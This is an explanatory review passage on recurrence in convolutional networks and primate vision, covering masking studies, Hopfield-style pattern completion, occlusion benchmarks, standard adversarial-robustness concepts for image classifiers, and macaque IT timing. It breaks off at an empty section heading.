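# Lateral recurrence in convolutional networks and primate vision: recognizing degraded images and resisting adversarial perturbations

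## Recurrence, degraded images and adversarial perturbations: the basic concepts

A connection in a brain or an artificial neural network is recurrent if it makes a unit's later activity depend on the earlier activity of its own layer or a higher one. The visual cortex of monkeys and humans has many recurrent connections, but the convolutional networks that came to dominate image recognition in the 2010s mostly lack them. Convolutional networks apply the same small set of weights at every position of an image, and in their usual feedforward form they pass activity from the first layer to the last only once.

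Primates can recognize objects behind a fence, in a pile of other things or in fog, where simple feedforward networks fail. Brain recordings suggest that recurrence contributes to this ability, and some recurrent convolutional networks also cope with occlusion and clutter. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, often too small for a person to notice, that is computed to make a particular classifier err. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, write that small changes to an image do not fool human vision. Because human vision is recurrent, recurrence might protect networks against these perturbations too. But the cortex differs from a feedforward network in many other ways, so even if they are right about human vision, recurrence may not be the reason.

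### The ventral stream and its connections

Object recognition in primates depends on the ventral stream, a chain of cortical areas that runs from V1, at the back of the brain, through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) reports that in the macaque each area begins to respond about 10 ms after the one before it, and that a first wave of activity has spread through much of IT roughly 100 ms after an image appears. This implies that V1 begins to respond at about 70 ms. Human responses seem to come later. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* reports a median onset of 138.5 ms in the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the temporal lobe.

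In that first wave, the firing of a few hundred IT neurons over about 50 ms is enough for a linear decoder (a weighted sum of firing rates, followed by a threshold) to identify the object in view, even when its position or size changes. DiCarlo and colleagues therefore take as their working hypothesis that "core recognition", the rapid naming of an object seen for less than 200 ms without an advance cue, is largely feedforward. This hypothesis still allows for other processing on harder images.

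Feedforward connections run from a lower area to a higher one, lateral connections join units of the same area, and feedback connections run from a higher area to a lower one. Lateral and feedback connections are both recurrent. In the cortex, feedforward and feedback fibres can be told apart by where they end. Feedforward fibres end in the middle of an area's six layers of cells, and feedback fibres end above and below. O'Reilly, Wyatte and colleagues (2013), in *Recurrent Processing during Object Recognition*, add that the connections within an area include both excitatory and inhibitory ones, and that almost every area that receives fibres from another sends fibres back. Feedback can be fast. Wyatte, Jilk and O'Reilly (2014), in *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions*, cite delays as short as 10 ms between an area's first response and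 the arrival of its feedback one area down. Feedback could therefore act after IT's first response and before categorization is complete, at around 150 ms by their estimate.

Wyatte and colleagues illustrate what this exchange might contribute with the example of a bicycle whose wheels are the only visible part. IT neurons that respond to wheels fire. Through learned associations between parts, their feedback excites lower-level neurons that respond to frames and handlebars. These then activate the remaining IT neurons that would have responded to a whole bicycle.

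It is less clear how the same loop would respond to an adversarial perturbation. If the first wave pointed to the wrong object, feedback could fill in the wrong parts. O’Reilly and colleagues, who favor recurrent models, acknowledge a milder version of this problem on simple tasks, where recurrence can slightly reduce accuracy because small errors grow over repeated exchanges.

### Unrolling a recurrent network

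For an artificial network with one recurrent layer, a single line describes the computation:

h(t) = f(W_in x + W_rec h(t−1))

Here x is the image, h(t) is the activity of the layer at step t, W_in holds the weights from the image to the layer, and W_rec holds the lateral weights from the layer to itself. The function f is a simple nonlinearity, such as one that sets negative values to zero. In a network with several layers, each layer has its own equation of this form, with the activity of the layer below in place of x. Feedback adds a third term, which is the activity of the layer above at the previous step multiplied by another set of weights.

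In a convolutional network, these weights are small filters. A 3 by 3 lateral filter links a unit only to its immediate neighbours, but each further step extends the unit's reach by one position in every direction. Information from the visible part of an object can therefore spread across a hidden part.

Start with no activity, so that h(0) = 0, and run the layer for three steps:

h(1) = f(W_in x)

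h(2) = f(W_in x + W_rec h(1))

h(3) = f(W_in x + W_rec h(2))

These lines describe a feedforward network with three layers and no loop. Every layer receives the image directly, and the layers share their weights. Engineers call this rewriting "unrolling". Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020) point out in *Going in circles is the way forward* that it works for any recurrent network that runs for a finite number of steps.

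Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte argue that recurrence is still needed even though a recurrent network can be unrolled into a feedforward one. The unrolled version needs a separate copy of the units and connections for every step, whereas the recurrent network reuses them, so a computation that fits in a brain or a phone in recurrent form may not fit when unrolled. A recurrent network can also stop early on an easy image and run longer on a hard one, while the depth of a feedforward network is fixed. Unrolling complicates comparisons between the two kinds of network, though, because a recurrent network that beats a shallow feedforward one has also had more steps of computation, and its advantage may come from those steps alone.

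A single unit shows how recurrent steps affect a disturbance. Let W_in be 1, W_rec 0.5 and the input 1. The activity is then 1, 1.5 and 1.75 over the first three steps, and it approaches 2. Raising the input by 0.1 raises the third value by 0.175. With an inhibitory recurrent weight of −0.5, the third value is 0.75 and the same disturbance raises it by only 0.075, but the signal has shrunk in the same proportion, so the unit is no better protected. Recurrence can help only through weights across many units that treat signal and disturbance differently, and the update rule does not guarantee that training will find such weights.

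### What backward masking is taken to show

Researchers can delete the recurrent connections in an artificial network and test the effect. In human subjects they mostly rely on an indirect method, backward masking, in which they flash an image briefly and follow it almost at once with a second, irrelevant image, the mask. Wyatte and colleagues explain that the first wave of activity from the target travels up the ventral stream ahead of the mask. By the time feedback about the target returns to the lower areas, those areas are already processing the mask, so the feedback no longer matches their activity. If a mask impairs recognition of occluded objects more than recognition of clear ones, researchers conclude that occluded objects depend more on recurrence.

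Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025) based their experiment on this reasoning in *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*. They showed a mask after a gap of either 17 ms or 600 ms following the image, and attributed the difference in brain activity between the two conditions to recurrence. Single-cell recordings give the method some support. According to *Probing feedforward and feedback contributions to awareness with visual masking*, masks suppress the activity of V1 neurons later than about 100 ms after the image and generally do not affect the earlier response.

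This reasoning assumes that the mask leaves the feedforward wave intact, which not everyone accepts. *Beyond core object recognition* describes an older theory by Breitmeyer and Ganz, in which the mask's signal travels through a fast channel and disrupts the target's signal in a slower one. If masks work this way, a masking effect is not evidence of recurrence.

Macknik and Martinez-Conde (2008), in *The role of feedback in visual masking and visual processing*, reject both this theory and the feedback account. They hold that mask and target inhibit each other through connections between neighbouring neurons. They think the late V1 response that a mask removes is an after-discharge, a burst triggered by the target's disappearance. Their best argument is that the burst comes later when the target stays on longer, whereas feedback triggered by the target's appearance should arrive at the same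 time regardless of how long the target stays on.

This disagreement is partly about terminology. Macknik and Martinez-Conde call lateral inhibition feedforward, but it connects units within the same area, so it is lateral and therefore recurrent. *Beyond core object recognition* also classifies it this way. But the disagreement is also substantive, because if they are right, we can learn little from masking about signals from higher areas.

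Much of the theoretical argument concerns metacontrast masking, in which the mask lies right next to the target without overlapping it. *Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing*, which defends feedback, deals mainly with this kind of masking. Experiments on object recognition often use pattern masks instead, which cover the place where the target was. For example, Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025) used scrambled photographs in *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*. Conclusions about one kind of masking may not carry over to the other.

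Researchers disagree about what masking disrupts. Maniquet and colleagues describe it, without qualification, as a technique that selectively disrupts recurrent processing. Silverstein (2015), in *A computational investigation of feedforward and feedback processing in metacontrast backward masking*, concludes from a simulation that inhibition during feedforward processing and interrupted feedback may both play a part. Xie and colleagues admit that their central assumption is "not undoubted". They consider the possibility that an early mask simply leaves a weaker signal relative to the noise, but give reasons against it. They add that their design cannot separate lateral connections from feedback. A masking effect seems to be moderate evidence that processing after the first feedforward wave matters, but very little evidence about which connections are responsible.

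### Average case and worst case

The word "robustness" covers two quantities that differ in a way that matters for everything that follows. Natural degradation is a loss of image quality that nobody chose with the classifier in view, such as occlusion, clutter, blur or noise. The obvious way to score a classifier on it is to take an average over images and over random corruptions, and Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness in this way. Adversarial robustness replaces the average over corruptions by the worst one in a permitted set. Write f(x) for the label that the classifier gives to image x, y for the correct label, and 1[...] for a quantity that is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise:

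| Natural degradation | Adversarial perturbation |
|---|---|
| average over images (x, y) and corruptions c of 1[f(c(x)) = y] | average over images (x, y) of the minimum, over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, of 1[f(x + δ) = y] |

On the left, c is a corruption drawn at random from a list. Hendrycks and Dietterich's list, ImageNet-C, has 15 types of corruption in four families (noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts), each at five levels of severity. They ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how a network handles damage new to it.

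On the right, δ is a change to the pixel values and ε is the limit on its size. (Hendrycks and Dietterich print this formula with the minimum outside the average, which taken literally means one perturbation for all images. Attacks normally compute a separate one for each image.)

The subscript p denotes the norm used to measure the size of the perturbation. Under the L-infinity norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε. Under the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes may not exceed ε. In either case the permitted changes form a "ball" around the image, and the shape of the ball depends on the norm. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If these run from 0 to 1, an L2 limit of 0.5 lets the adversary change one value by 0.5 or all of them by about 0.009. An L-infinity limit of 8/255, a common choice for images of this size, allows every value to change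 by about 0.03 at once.

Suppose that 999 out of every 1,000 permitted changes leave a classifier's answer correct on every image, and the remaining one always causes an error. The average accuracy over changes is 99.9%, but the worst-case accuracy is zero. Within a single ball, worst-case accuracy can never exceed average accuracy and can be far lower. A later section explains the geometry behind this.

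The two formulas also usually apply to different images. Covering half of an object changes many pixels by large amounts, which puts the image well outside any ball that an adversary is allowed to use. The change inside the ball that makes the network fail may be one that no weather or camera would produce. So neither score sets a limit on the other, and we can't infer from a network's success with occlusion alone how it will perform under attack.

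Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack of a stated type and size. Since the perturbation δ can always be zero, true worst-case accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

### How attacks search for the worst case

Attacks are search procedures, because it is impossible to try every δ in the ball and an exact minimum usually can't be computed for large networks. Most attacks use the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the pixels. The loss measures how wrong the network's answer is, and the gradient shows, for each pixel value, whether raising it slightly would make the answer worse.

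The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes this gradient once and moves every pixel value by the full ε in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

This single-step attack takes little compute, but it is crude because the gradient describes the loss only near the starting point, and a full step may overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Whenever a step leaves the ball, PGD moves the image back to the nearest permitted point, which is the "projection" in the name. Attackers often run PGD for tens or hundreds of steps, from several random starting points.

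A badly tuned PGD attack makes a network look more robust than it is. AutoAttack is a standard ensemble of four attacks intended to reduce that risk. It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, a method that looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, and a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if the network still classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

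Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, covers white-box attacks, black-box attacks and transferability separately. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the network, including its weights and gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and observe the outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute network and tries it on the target, hoping that both make the same mistake.

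Robust accuracy measured with any attack is an upper bound on the true value. It counts every image for which that attack found no error, and a better attack may find errors on some of them. The measured value can be far too high when a network has gradient masking, meaning that harmful perturbations exist but the gradients do not help the attack find them.

Unrolling a recurrent network turns it into an ordinary feedforward network, so a white-box attacker can follow the gradient back through every step, and recurrence alone does not hide the gradient. But the attacker also needs to know how many steps the network runs. A perturbation computed against the network's output after three steps and tested on its output after ten is in effect a transfer attack. High accuracy under that attack is weaker evidence of robustness than high accuracy under an attack computed through all ten steps.

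## Recognizing objects that are mostly hidden: human recordings and an attractor model

People can often name an object from a few scattered fragments. In *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2018) used this ability to study recurrence. They interrupted recognition with masks and compared the effect with recordings from inside the human brain. Then they added recurrent connections to a feedforward network to see whether it could complete the fragments.

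### Recognition from fragments, with and without a mask

The images came from 325 pictures of animals, chairs, faces, fruits and vehicles. The researchers made 40 partial versions of each picture by revealing only randomly chosen parts through "bubbles" (soft round windows), which gave 13,000 partial images. In the main experiment, 21 subjects saw each image for 25 to 150 ms and picked one of the five categories, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. After each image, either the screen turned gray or a noise pattern (the mask) appeared in the same place.

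Without the mask, subjects chose correctly 80% of the time when about 35% of the object was visible, and 59% of the time when about 10% was. Longer exposures helped a little. With the mask, accuracy on partial objects dropped steeply at exposures of 100 ms or less, while accuracy on whole objects dropped only at the shortest exposures. *Beyond core object recognition* similarly reports that masks impaired recognition only when part of the object was covered.

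We would expect this asymmetry if fragments need recurrent processing and whole objects mostly don't. But accuracy on whole objects was close to its ceiling, so a simpler explanation is also possible. If a mask weakened the signal from every image equally and had no special effect on recurrence, whole objects would still provide enough evidence for recognition but fragments would not, which would produce the same result.

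Two variations extended the main result. In one, 15 subjects saw objects behind a black surface, and in the other, 23 subjects sorted unfamiliar shapes into new categories. In both, recognition held up when little was visible, and masks impaired it. The results with unfamiliar shapes show that people can recognize partly hidden members of a category without having seen such examples before, although the subjects had a lifetime of experience with other partly hidden objects.

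### Later responses to fragments in the human brain

The recordings came from epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted to find where their seizures began. Tang, Buia and colleagues (2014) published them in *Spatiotemporal dynamics underlying object completion in human ventral visual cortex*. An earlier memo from the same project, *A role for recurrent processing in object completion* (2014), describes 1,699 electrodes in 18 patients. Each electrode picked up a field potential, the summed electrical activity of many nearby cells. At 113 electrodes the signal distinguished between categories of whole objects, and at 30 it also did so when only 9 to 25% of the object was visible.

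The signal became selective later for fragments than for whole objects. At one electrode in the fusiform gyrus, it distinguished the categories after 100 ms for whole objects and after 320 ms for fragments. Across 22 electrodes in the main experiment, the median delay was 117 ms by one statistical measure and 158 ms by another. Contrast explains some of the delay, because a fragment on a gray background has less contrast than a whole object. When the researchers equalized contrast for six more patients, the median delays were 73 and 93 ms, although only eight electrodes were selective in both conditions.

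These delays are longer than those Tang and colleagues give in their 2018 paper. They cite the same recordings there, together with work on monkeys, but put the delay at about 50 ms in one passage and 50 to 100 ms in another. Either figure leaves time for recurrence, because feedback may need as little as 10 ms to travel between neighbouring areas.

Weak input can delay responses even in a purely feedforward chain, because each neuron takes longer to reach its firing threshold, so a delay alone does not establish recurrence. Tang, Buia and colleagues addressed part of this objection by showing that the delay remained after they accounted for response size and selectivity strength. They also found longer delays in higher visual areas, which they took as a sign of recurrence there. Field potentials cannot separate lateral connections from feedback, but later recordings in macaque IT, V4 and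 prefrontal cortex provide more evidence on that question.

If the delay and the masking effect have a common cause, masks should most impair recognition of the partial images that the brain takes longest to process. For the 2018 paper, the researchers selected two electrodes with strong selective signals and took 650 partial images from those recording sessions. They showed the same images, followed by masks, to 33 new subjects. For each image, they plotted accuracy against exposure time and defined a masking index as one minus the normalized area under the curve. The index runs from 0, when the mask has no effect, to 0.8, when it reduces subjects to guessing.

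One fragment of an object produced a peak response at 206 ms and had a masking index of 3%. Another fragment of the same object produced a peak at 248 ms and had an index of 20%. Across the 158 fragments from the two electrodes' preferred categories, response latency correlated with masking index (r = 0.37, p = 0.004), even after correcting for image difficulty. The correlation was not significant for fragments from other categories.

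A correlation of 0.37 means one quantity accounts for about 14% of the variation in the other. The true relation may well be stronger, since each latency came from a single trial and the masking data came from different people. But we can't tell from only two electrodes, selected for their strong signals, whether the relation holds across the ventral stream.

### How a network can complete a pattern

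A network that John Hopfield described in 1982 is one model of how a brain might use the extra time. Every unit in a Hopfield network connects to every other unit in the same layer, so all the connections are lateral. The weights store a set of patterns. If the layer's activity starts close enough to one of them, repeated updates move it to that pattern, where it stays. The stored patterns are therefore called attractors.

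The following example illustrates the principle and is not an experimental result. Take a layer of eight units, each of which can be +1 or −1, and store two patterns in it:

p₁ = (+, +, +, +, −, −, −, −)

p₂ = (+, −, +, −, +, −, +, −)

The weights are W = (p₁p₁ᵀ + p₂p₂ᵀ)/8. Two units excite each other if their signs match in both patterns and inhibit each other if their signs differ in both. If their signs match in only one pattern, the weight between them is zero.

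To update the layer, multiply its current state h by W and keep only the signs. The product has a simple form:

W h = (a p₁ + b p₂)/8

Here a is the overlap between h and p₁, which is the number of units that match minus the number that don't, and b is the overlap between h and p₂. If one overlap is positive and larger than the other, all eight units take that pattern's signs.

To simulate occlusion, we keep the first three units of p₁ and set the other five to zero. The overlap is 3 with p₁ and 1 with p₂. The product is (0.5, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, −0.25, −0.5, −0.25, −0.5), whose signs match p₁ exactly, so one update fills in the five missing units.

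The next case keeps all eight units of p₁ but flips the signs of units 2, 4 and 5. Five units are correct, more than in the first case. But the overlap is 2 with p₁ and 6 with p₂, so the update produces p₂.

| Starting state | Overlap with p₁ | Overlap with p₂ | State after one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ unchanged | 8 | 0 | p₁ |
| First three units of p₁, the rest zero | 3 | 1 | p₁ |
| p₁ with unit 2 flipped | 6 | 2 | p₁ |
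| p₁ with units 2, 4 and 5 flipped | 2 | 6 | p₂ |

Completion fills in missing evidence, but false evidence can make it settle on the wrong pattern. A single flipped unit doesn't cause an error here. Three flipped units do, because they are three of the four units where the two stored patterns differ (units 2, 4, 5 and 7), and an attacker would choose them for that reason. Once the layer reaches p₂, it stays there, and its final state contains no sign that it started closer to p₁ than a random pattern would be.

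### Adding a memory to AlexNet

Tang and colleagues based their model on AlexNet, an eight-layer feedforward convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used the activity of fc7, the 4,096-unit layer just before the read-out. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish the five categories using fc7 activity for whole objects, then tested it on fragments of objects it had not been trained on.

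AlexNet did much better than chance on these fragments but worse than people whenever less than 40% of the object was visible. Four deeper convolutional networks (VGG16, VGG19, InceptionV3 and ResNet50) also did worse than people. Training AlexNet further on the 325 whole objects did not help at low visibility. In AlexNet's fc7 layer, the representations of fragments from different categories were more similar to one another than to those of the whole objects they came from, so boundaries drawn between whole objects helped little in classifying the fragments.

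The recurrent version added lateral connections within fc7 and left all of AlexNet's feedforward weights as they were. It processed a fragment as follows:

1. AlexNet computes its usual activity up to fc6, the layer below fc7. The feedforward weights from fc6 give the starting state of fc7, which the model reduces to two values per unit.
2. The lateral weights update the state by h(t) = satlins(W_h h(t−1)). The function satlins leaves values between −1 and 1 alone and cuts off anything beyond them.
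3. The updates continue until no unit changes sign from one step to the next.
4. A classifier reads the category from the final state.

The researchers calculated all the lateral weights from the fc7 activity for whole objects, with one attractor per object, and did not use the partial images. They used a standard MATLAB routine, newhop, which has a more elaborate rule than the one in the eight-unit example.

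The recurrent model classified 57% of the partial images correctly, a significant improvement on fc7 alone. Its accuracy levelled off after about 10 to 20 steps. By then its representations of the fragments had moved closer to those of whole objects in the same category, and roughly the same objects were hard for the model and for people. The model's pattern of successes after few steps was most like people's at short exposures, while its pattern after many steps was most like people's at long exposures. Faces were an exception, since people recognized them much better than the model did.

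Adding the same kind of connections to VGG16 also raised its accuracy. The farther a fragment's activity in AlexNet's fc7 layer was from the average for whole objects in its category, the later the brain tended to respond to it (r = 0.30). This would make sense if a more distorted starting state takes longer to settle.

To imitate masking, Tang and colleagues fed the network the fc6 activity for the noise pattern after a chosen number of steps. Accuracy was 58% when the mask came after 256 steps and 37% when it came after two. People also did worse when the mask came earlier, but so would almost any network that needs time to settle. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the model's steps do not translate directly into milliseconds, so its timing cannot be compared more closely with the human data.

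### What the model leaves open

The model had one attractor for each whole object, so its memory seems to have held the same objects whose fragments it later had to complete, while the feedforward classifier had to generalize to objects outside its training set. If the memory contained information that the feedforward version lacked, the comparison overstates the model's advance on AlexNet. Training AlexNet on all 325 whole objects did not improve it, which partly answers this concern, but ordinary training on a picture is not the same as storing it as a fixed point.

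A separate attractor for each known object is also an odd explanation for how people handle new ones. The recurrent connections did help with the unfamiliar shapes, but this kind of memory has to store the whole shape first. Tang and colleagues present the model as a proof of principle, and it is best read that way.

The Hopfield model uses the image only to set its starting state. In the recurrent equation of the previous section, the input x entered at every update and could correct a layer that was moving toward the wrong answer. If the Hopfield model's starting state is closer to the wrong object, later updates cannot use the image to correct the error.

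Hidden pixels can produce such a state. In the eight-unit example, a hidden unit was set to zero, but the AlexNet model reduces each fc7 unit to one of two values, neither of which means "unknown". Hiding pixels therefore gives some of the memory's inputs the wrong sign, and some of the model's errors may be cases where the memory settled on the wrong object.

The main test images at least excluded one source of false evidence, the shape of the occluder. O'Reilly and colleagues did the same in their simulations by using blurred blobs, because their model could not tell whether an edge belonged to the object or to the occluder. People seem to tell them apart well. Subjects who saw a black occluder in front of the objects did better than a separate group who saw only the fragments.

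Tang and colleagues kept partial objects out of training in the main experiment because they thought it unfair to compare a model trained on them with one that was not. In the preprint, Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2017) include a recurrent model and an AlexNet that were both trained on partial objects, but they warn against comparing those results directly with the main ones. The main experiment therefore tests whether a network can generalize from whole objects to fragments, and we can't infer from the feedforward networks' failures what the same architecture could learn from fragments.

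The most general objection is that anyone can unroll a recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps into a feedforward one. The paper acknowledges this and does not claim to rule out every feedforward architecture. Its case for recurrence rests on economy and flexibility, which van Bergen and Kriegeskorte later stressed too.

### Current networks on heavily hidden objects

The feedforward baselines of 2018 were all convolutional, and the newest dated from 2015. Transformers have since become a common alternative. A transformer cuts the image into patches and uses attention, an operation in which each patch collects information from other patches according to their relevance, so information from one visible part can reach a distant one within a single layer. Standard vision transformers are still feedforward, because activity passes through the layers once.

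Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition*, compared such networks with people on objects cropped from videos, where real things such as other animals got in the way. All the networks had learned from ImageNet and then from unobstructed examples of the 23 categories. Twenty people each labelled 200 images from a set of 552, and the researchers excluded two of them for unusually low accuracy. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for people and for some of the networks, including the best one, a transformer called Swin-B trained with a method that blends pairs of images:

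| | Nothing hidden | Up to 50% hidden | More than 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (convolutional) | 75.5 | 67.4 | 55.4 |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 76.1 | 69.6 | 58.7 |
| ResNeXt-50 (convolutional) | 79.9 | 69.0 | 62.0 |
| Swin-B with blended images (transformer) | 94.0 | 83.7 | 77.2 |
| People | 94.7 | 86.2 | 80.0 |

On the most heavily hidden objects, Swin-B came within three percentage points of people. With 184 images at each level, that is about five images. VGG-16, one of the networks from the 2018 comparison, was almost 25 points behind people. Networks that did better with hidden objects mostly did better with fully visible ones too, and Kassaw and colleagues conclude that none of them had an advantage specific to occlusion. CompositionalNet, a network built for occluded objects, got only 44% right when more than half of the object was hidden.

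This weakens the argument from the failure of feedforward networks, but it isn't conclusive. Objects "more than 50% hidden" are generally less obscured than those in the 2018 fragments, which often left only 10 to 35% of the object visible. The researchers also removed small and blurred images from the set that people saw. On their full test set, Swin-B's accuracy for the most heavily hidden objects was 59.7%, and there is no human figure for comparison.

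The kind of occluder also affects how the network compares with people. When Kassaw and colleagues covered objects with solid gray boxes, Swin-B stayed close to human accuracy even at high occlusion. Grids and slanted lines that covered the same share of the object opened a clear gap, about nine points wider at the highest level. In another test, scattered squares up to four pixels wide hurt the network more, relative to people, than squares of eight pixels or more. The researchers suggest that an occluder smaller than a patch contaminates the patch, while a larger one covers whole patches that attention can filter out. Only five people took part in each of these tests, with 50 images each, so the gap sizes are approximate.

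A fine grid resembles the scattered fragments of the 2018 experiment more than a solid box does, because it also breaks the object into many pieces. Current feedforward networks may still fall short on fine grids, although nobody in this comparison tested whether recurrence would help.

The colour of whatever hides an object can also affect people and networks differently. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) covered half of each picture with horizontal stripes that were black, matched the object's colours or matched the background's. They flashed each image for 150 ms, followed it with a mask, and asked 165 people whether the next, uncovered image showed the same kind of object. People were right 93.0% of the time without stripes, 87.4% with black stripes and 85.5% with background-coloured stripes. The older convolutional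 networks, by contrast, did worst with black stripes.

The networks had to choose among 1,000 labels, so their accuracy is not comparable with the human figures, and there were only 80 base images. Even so, ViT-B/16, a transformer, classified 71 of the 80 images correctly in every condition that King and colleagues used to analyze its activity, while the convolutional ResNet-101 managed only 18. ViT has no recurrence, so something else must allow it to cope with stripes over half of the image.

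### Using knowledge of the occluder

Kang, Midler and colleagues (2026) tested the contribution of recurrence more directly in *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away*. They trained 23 network architectures on pictures of two overlapping items of clothing or footwear, in which the front item hid 50 to 75% of the one behind. Recurrent networks were more accurate than feedforward ones with the same number of layers. But a feedforward network with twelve convolutional layers nearly matched the best recurrent one, which supports the 2018 caveat. Accuracy depended more on the number of successive computations than on whether they came from layers or from repeated steps.

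Recurrence in the same networks may also help with "explaining away", which the Hopfield model does not do. Explaining away means recognizing the occluder and attributing the hidden object's strange or missing features to it. Most of the recurrent networks identified the hidden item better if they had to name the front item one step earlier. Having to name the hidden item first did not help them identify the front item, which was already fully visible.

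Kang and colleagues then replaced a network's internal state after the first step with the state from an image that had a different front item but the same hidden one. The network became worse at recognizing the hidden item, while its accuracy on the front item hardly changed. This is good evidence that it used information about the front item to recognize the hidden one. Feedforward networks could do something similar if an early layer identified the front item and a later layer identified the hidden one, so the order of the computations seems to matter more than recurrence.

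An occluder's edges are misleading evidence about the object behind it. Explaining away discounts those edges by attributing them to the occluder. This requires a cause that can be recognized, such as a fence or a shoe, and an adversarial perturbation too faint to notice may not qualify.

Kang and colleagues also looked for explaining away in people. Subjects saw a single item, then a pair of overlapping items, and had to name the hidden one. They were right 76.5% of the time when the single item had been the occluder, compared with 72.5% when it had been a random item, and they answered about 40 ms faster after seeing the occluder. The difference appeared at low, medium and high occlusion. However, only 41 of the 182 online participants passed the quality checks, and a preview of the occluder could help just by making the two outlines easier to separate. The result supports the idea that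 people use what they know about an occluder, but it doesn't show that recurrent connections carry that knowledge.

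## Images that macaque IT solves late

Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream's execution*, set out to disprove the hypothesis that core object recognition needs no recurrence. One of them, DiCarlo, had helped to propose in 2012 that core object recognition was largely feedforward. The team searched for images that primates recognize well and a feedforward network does not, then measured how long macaque IT took to represent the object in each one. Tang and colleagues, by contrast, chose the kind of difficulty in advance, hiding parts of objects because they expected recognition of the rest to need recurrence.

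### Choosing images by a network's errors

The set contained 1,320 images, 132 for each of ten objects (bear, elephant, face, apple, car, dog, chair, plane, bird and zebra). In 1,120 of them, a computer-generated object appeared on an unrelated background at a random position, size and angle. The other 200 were photographs. Some objects were blurred, deformed, partly hidden or surrounded by clutter.

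Each image appeared for 100 ms, followed by a blank screen for 100 ms. The subject then saw two objects and chose the one that had been in the image. Eighty-eight people did this online, and two monkeys answered by moving their eyes.

Percentages of correct answers can mislead here, because a monkey that picks the bear whenever it is unsure will do well on pictures of bears. The researchers therefore scored each image with d′ ("d prime"), a measure that corrects for such preferences:

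d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

For a picture of a bear, the hit rate is the share of trials on which the subject chose the bear, averaged over the nine possible alternatives. The false alarm rate is the share of trials on which the subject chose the bear when the picture showed something else. The function z converts a rate to a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 93% becomes about 1.5. If two subjects have the same false alarm rate but hit rates of 50% and 93%, their d′ values differ by about 1.5.

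To score AlexNet in the same way, the researchers trained linear classifiers for the ten objects on its fc7 activity and tested them on other images from the set. They called an image a challenge image if the primates' d′ was at least 1.5 higher than AlexNet's, and a control image if the two differed by no more than 0.4. This gave 266 challenge images and 149 control images, with 905 in neither group.

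Kar and colleagues saw no property that distinguished the two groups of images. They also balanced the groups for monkey accuracy, so the challenge images were not simply the ones monkeys found hard. Reactions to challenge images were still slightly slower, by 12 ms in monkeys and 25 ms in people.

### Measuring when IT has the answer

While the monkeys did the task, electrodes recorded spikes at 424 sites in IT. The researchers computed the object solution time of an image in four steps:

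1. They counted the spikes at every site in separate windows of 10 ms.
2. For each window, they trained linear decoders to identify the ten objects from these counts, and tested them on images left out of the training.
3. They converted the decoders' outputs for each image into a d′, as they had done for the monkeys' choices.
4. They estimated the moment at which this d′ came up to the monkeys' own d′ for that image, within its margin of error.

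If monkeys reach a d′ of 1.7 on an image, and the decoders reach 1.4 at 120 ms and 2.0 at 130 ms, the object solution time is about 125 ms. Each image was shown enough times to estimate its solution time to within about 9 ms.

The decoders eventually matched the monkeys on about 91% of the challenge images and 97% of the control images. The median solution time was 145 ms for challenge images and 115 ms for control images. The true difference may be slightly larger than 30 ms, because the medians exclude images that the decoders never solved, and more of those were challenge images.

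### Checks on the 30 ms

Weak input does not explain IT's late solutions to challenge images well, although it can slow a purely feedforward chain and so made the delays in Tang and colleagues' recordings hard to interpret. IT began responding to both groups of images within 0.17 ms of each other, and response times at 151 V4 sites did not differ significantly. An image's solution time was also unrelated to when IT began responding to it (r = 0.009). The late response was stronger for challenge images, with firing rates about 17% higher around 150 ms.

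The researchers also tested whether a simple visual difference between the groups caused the delay. Most of the delay remained after they used an algorithm to equalize brightness, contrast and the mix of fine and coarse detail across 118 images from each group. The delay was also about 30 ms at every level of clutter, blur, contrast and object size they examined.

| Condition | Delay for challenge images |
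|---|---|
| Main experiment | about 30 ms |
| Photographs only | about 33 ms |
| Low-level properties equalized | about 24 ms |
| Passive viewing | about 28 ms |
| Untrained monkeys | about 34 ms |

In the passive condition, the same monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a point while images appeared. The recordings from untrained monkeys came from earlier experiments with fewer sites and images, so the researchers measured the delay at a fixed d′ of 1.8 instead of at the animals' own accuracy. By that measure, trained monkeys showed a delay of about 30 ms. The extra processing therefore seems to start automatically, without depending on a decision or on practice with the task.

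### Predicting early and late responses

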